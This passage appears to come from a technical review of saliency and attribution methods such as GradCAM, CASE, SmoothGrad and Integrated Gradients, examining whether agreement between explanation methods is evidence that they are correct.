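GradCAM met the standard only on DenseNet-201, and only when it used the last convolutional layer. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19 its p-value was 1, which means its two maps usually shared more than half of their brightest pixels. GradCAM did separate a cat from a dog in the earlier photograph, but that picture contained two animals, whereas a network's first and second choices are often two names for the same object.

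CASE is the researchers' own modification of GradCAM. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class and averages their gradients. It then removes the component of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average, and builds the map from the rest.

If a network gives two breeds of terrier similar scores, the same ears and fur may support both classes, and faithful maps should then be similar. In a second experiment, Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that each map highlighted most strongly and measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. On ResNet-50, it fell by 0.13 to 0.14 for all six methods, with no significant difference between CASE and the others. So the maps that hardly changed with the class did highlight pixels that mattered to the prediction, but they couldn't explain why the network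 scored one terrier above the other.

ScoreCAM's good results also need some caution. It met Williamson and colleagues' standard on ResNet, but they observed that its maps there often looked identical for the two classes or were missing. The brightest 5% of a blank map is arbitrary, so blank maps may have lowered the measured overlap.

GradCAM and LayerCAM could both highlight the dog in an image whichever class we ask about. Their maps for "boxer" would then agree, but GradCAM's map for "boxer" would also agree with LayerCAM's map for "bulldog". If maps for different classes agree as well as maps for the same class, the agreement shows only that both methods highlight the dog and doesn't support any claim about why the network chose "boxer".

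### Training a network so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, showed that agreement can be a training goal. They trained small networks on three tables of data, each with six or seven features, to classify accurately and also to make the plain gradient agree with Integrated Gradients. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, which in their method amounts to:

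Loss = (1 − λ) × classification loss − λ × (μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson)

Both correlations compare the two methods' attributions. λ sets how much agreement matters compared with accuracy, and μ divides the agreement term between the two kinds of correlation. The paper's printed formula adds the correlations instead of subtracting them, which is probably an error, because minimising it would make the methods disagree. In most experiments λ was 0.5 and μ was 0.75.

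Agreement rose on data not used in training. On the California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% after ordinary training to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that the loss did not include. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%.

The cost in accuracy was small, and the networks still did better than logistic regression, a linear model.

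| Data | Logistic regression | Network, ordinary training | Network, trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement between explanations may give people more trust in them and makes the choice of method less important. They also say that agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and they don't claim that the explanations became more correct.

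They did check whether the methods agreed only because their explanations had become meaningless. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then counted how often at least one random feature appeared among the five most important. This would happen more than 98% of the time if the five were picked at random. For LIME on the electricity data, it happened 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1%.

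One result clearly went the other way, with the figure for SHAP on the housing data rising from 8.7% to 20.4%. Overall, the researchers seem right that the explanations didn't break down, but telling real features from random ones is a modest requirement, because a method could do that and still rank the real features wrongly.

The attribution methods did not change, so the gain in agreement came from a change in the networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the networks had become more nearly linear. This can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay made networks similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement. The new networks may be easier to explain correctly, or they may only have learned to produce matching attributions. A high score is consistent with both, so agreement is weaker evidence that attributions are correct when the networks were trained for it.

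### Comparing agreement with known answers

To find out whether methods that agree are usually right, we would need a model whose reference map we know. We could then check whether the methods match the reference more closely on images where they agree more. None of the studies discussed here ran this test directly.

Koenen and Wright come closest with their simulations, although they could only assume that the trained networks had learned the effects built into the data. In their results, some pairs of methods agree for different reasons.

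| Pair | Agreement with each other | Match with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Similar values | Correlations around zero for continuous features |
| Gradient × Input and LRP-0 in ReLU networks | Identical | Good for linear effects, moderate for nonlinear ones |
| Integrated Gradients from the average input, and Shapley-based methods | Very similar | High correlations throughout |

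LRP-0 is the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It agreed perfectly with Gradient × Input, but the two gave worse answers on nonlinear effects than the pair in the last row, which agreed less closely. Three pairs from one set of simulations can't establish how often high agreement is misleading, but they show that high agreement is not enough to identify the correct methods.

Koenen and Wright note that most image tests with known answers use pointing games, which check whether a map's highlights fall inside the region that should matter. Some use artificial scenes, such as the CLEVR-XAI data set, and others paste relevant and irrelevant patches onto photographs. The relevant region provides less information than a reference map because it doesn't rank the pixels inside the region.

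The answer key can also favour one family of methods. Koenen and Wright report that one earlier study of tabular data compared attributions with the exact gradients of a known formula, and another compared them with Shapley values. They object that gradients are the wrong standard for a method that divides the prediction among the features. With gradients as the answer key, the first pair in the table could score best.

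### When agreement is evidence

The best argument for trusting agreement is that different methods make different mistakes. If speckle causes a gradient map to highlight a bird's beak, there is no reason to expect occlusion to highlight it too. A region that several methods highlight is therefore less likely to be an artifact of one of them.

For example, suppose 10% of an image's regions matter to the network, and each method marks 70% of those regions and 20% of the rest. If one method marks a region, the probability that it matters is 28%, rising to 83% if three methods with independent errors all mark it.

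The calculation assumes that the methods mark regions independently of each other, both among the regions that matter and among those that don't. Within either group, a mark by one method must not make a mark by another more likely. Strong edges and central objects violate this assumption if they attract several methods at once.

Suppose all three methods mark some of the same unimportant regions, and their other errors are independent. Each method's overall error rate stays at 20%, so each is as accurate on its own as before.

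| Share of unimportant regions that all three methods mark for a common reason | Probability that a region matters if all three mark it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 27% |

In the last row, agreement among three methods provides no more evidence than a single method's mark. Choosing methods from different families helps because they are less likely to share a formula, but they still use the same image and network.

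Even when the methods correctly find a region that matters, they may not show what the network uses there. Arends and colleagues give the example of a highlighted T-wave, a part of each heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. The network may be responding to the wave's height, its shape, or the length of the interval that ends with it.

Averaging maps from several methods relies on the same independence. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention earlier work that combined explanations into new scores and improved their stability, among other measures. But averaging makes the errors that methods share more prominent, along with what they all get right.

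Suppose 30% of the variance in each of five maps comes from the reference map, 30% from an error that all the methods share, and 40% from noise unique to that map, with the three parts uncorrelated. Any two maps then correlate at 0.60, and each map correlates at 0.55 with both the reference and the shared error. Averaging the five maps raises both of these correlations to 0.66.

Now suppose the reference accounts for only 10% of the variance and the shared error for 50%. The average map correlates with the reference at 0.38 and with the shared error at 0.86. Any two of the five maps still correlate at 0.60, so the agreement matrix is the same in both cases.
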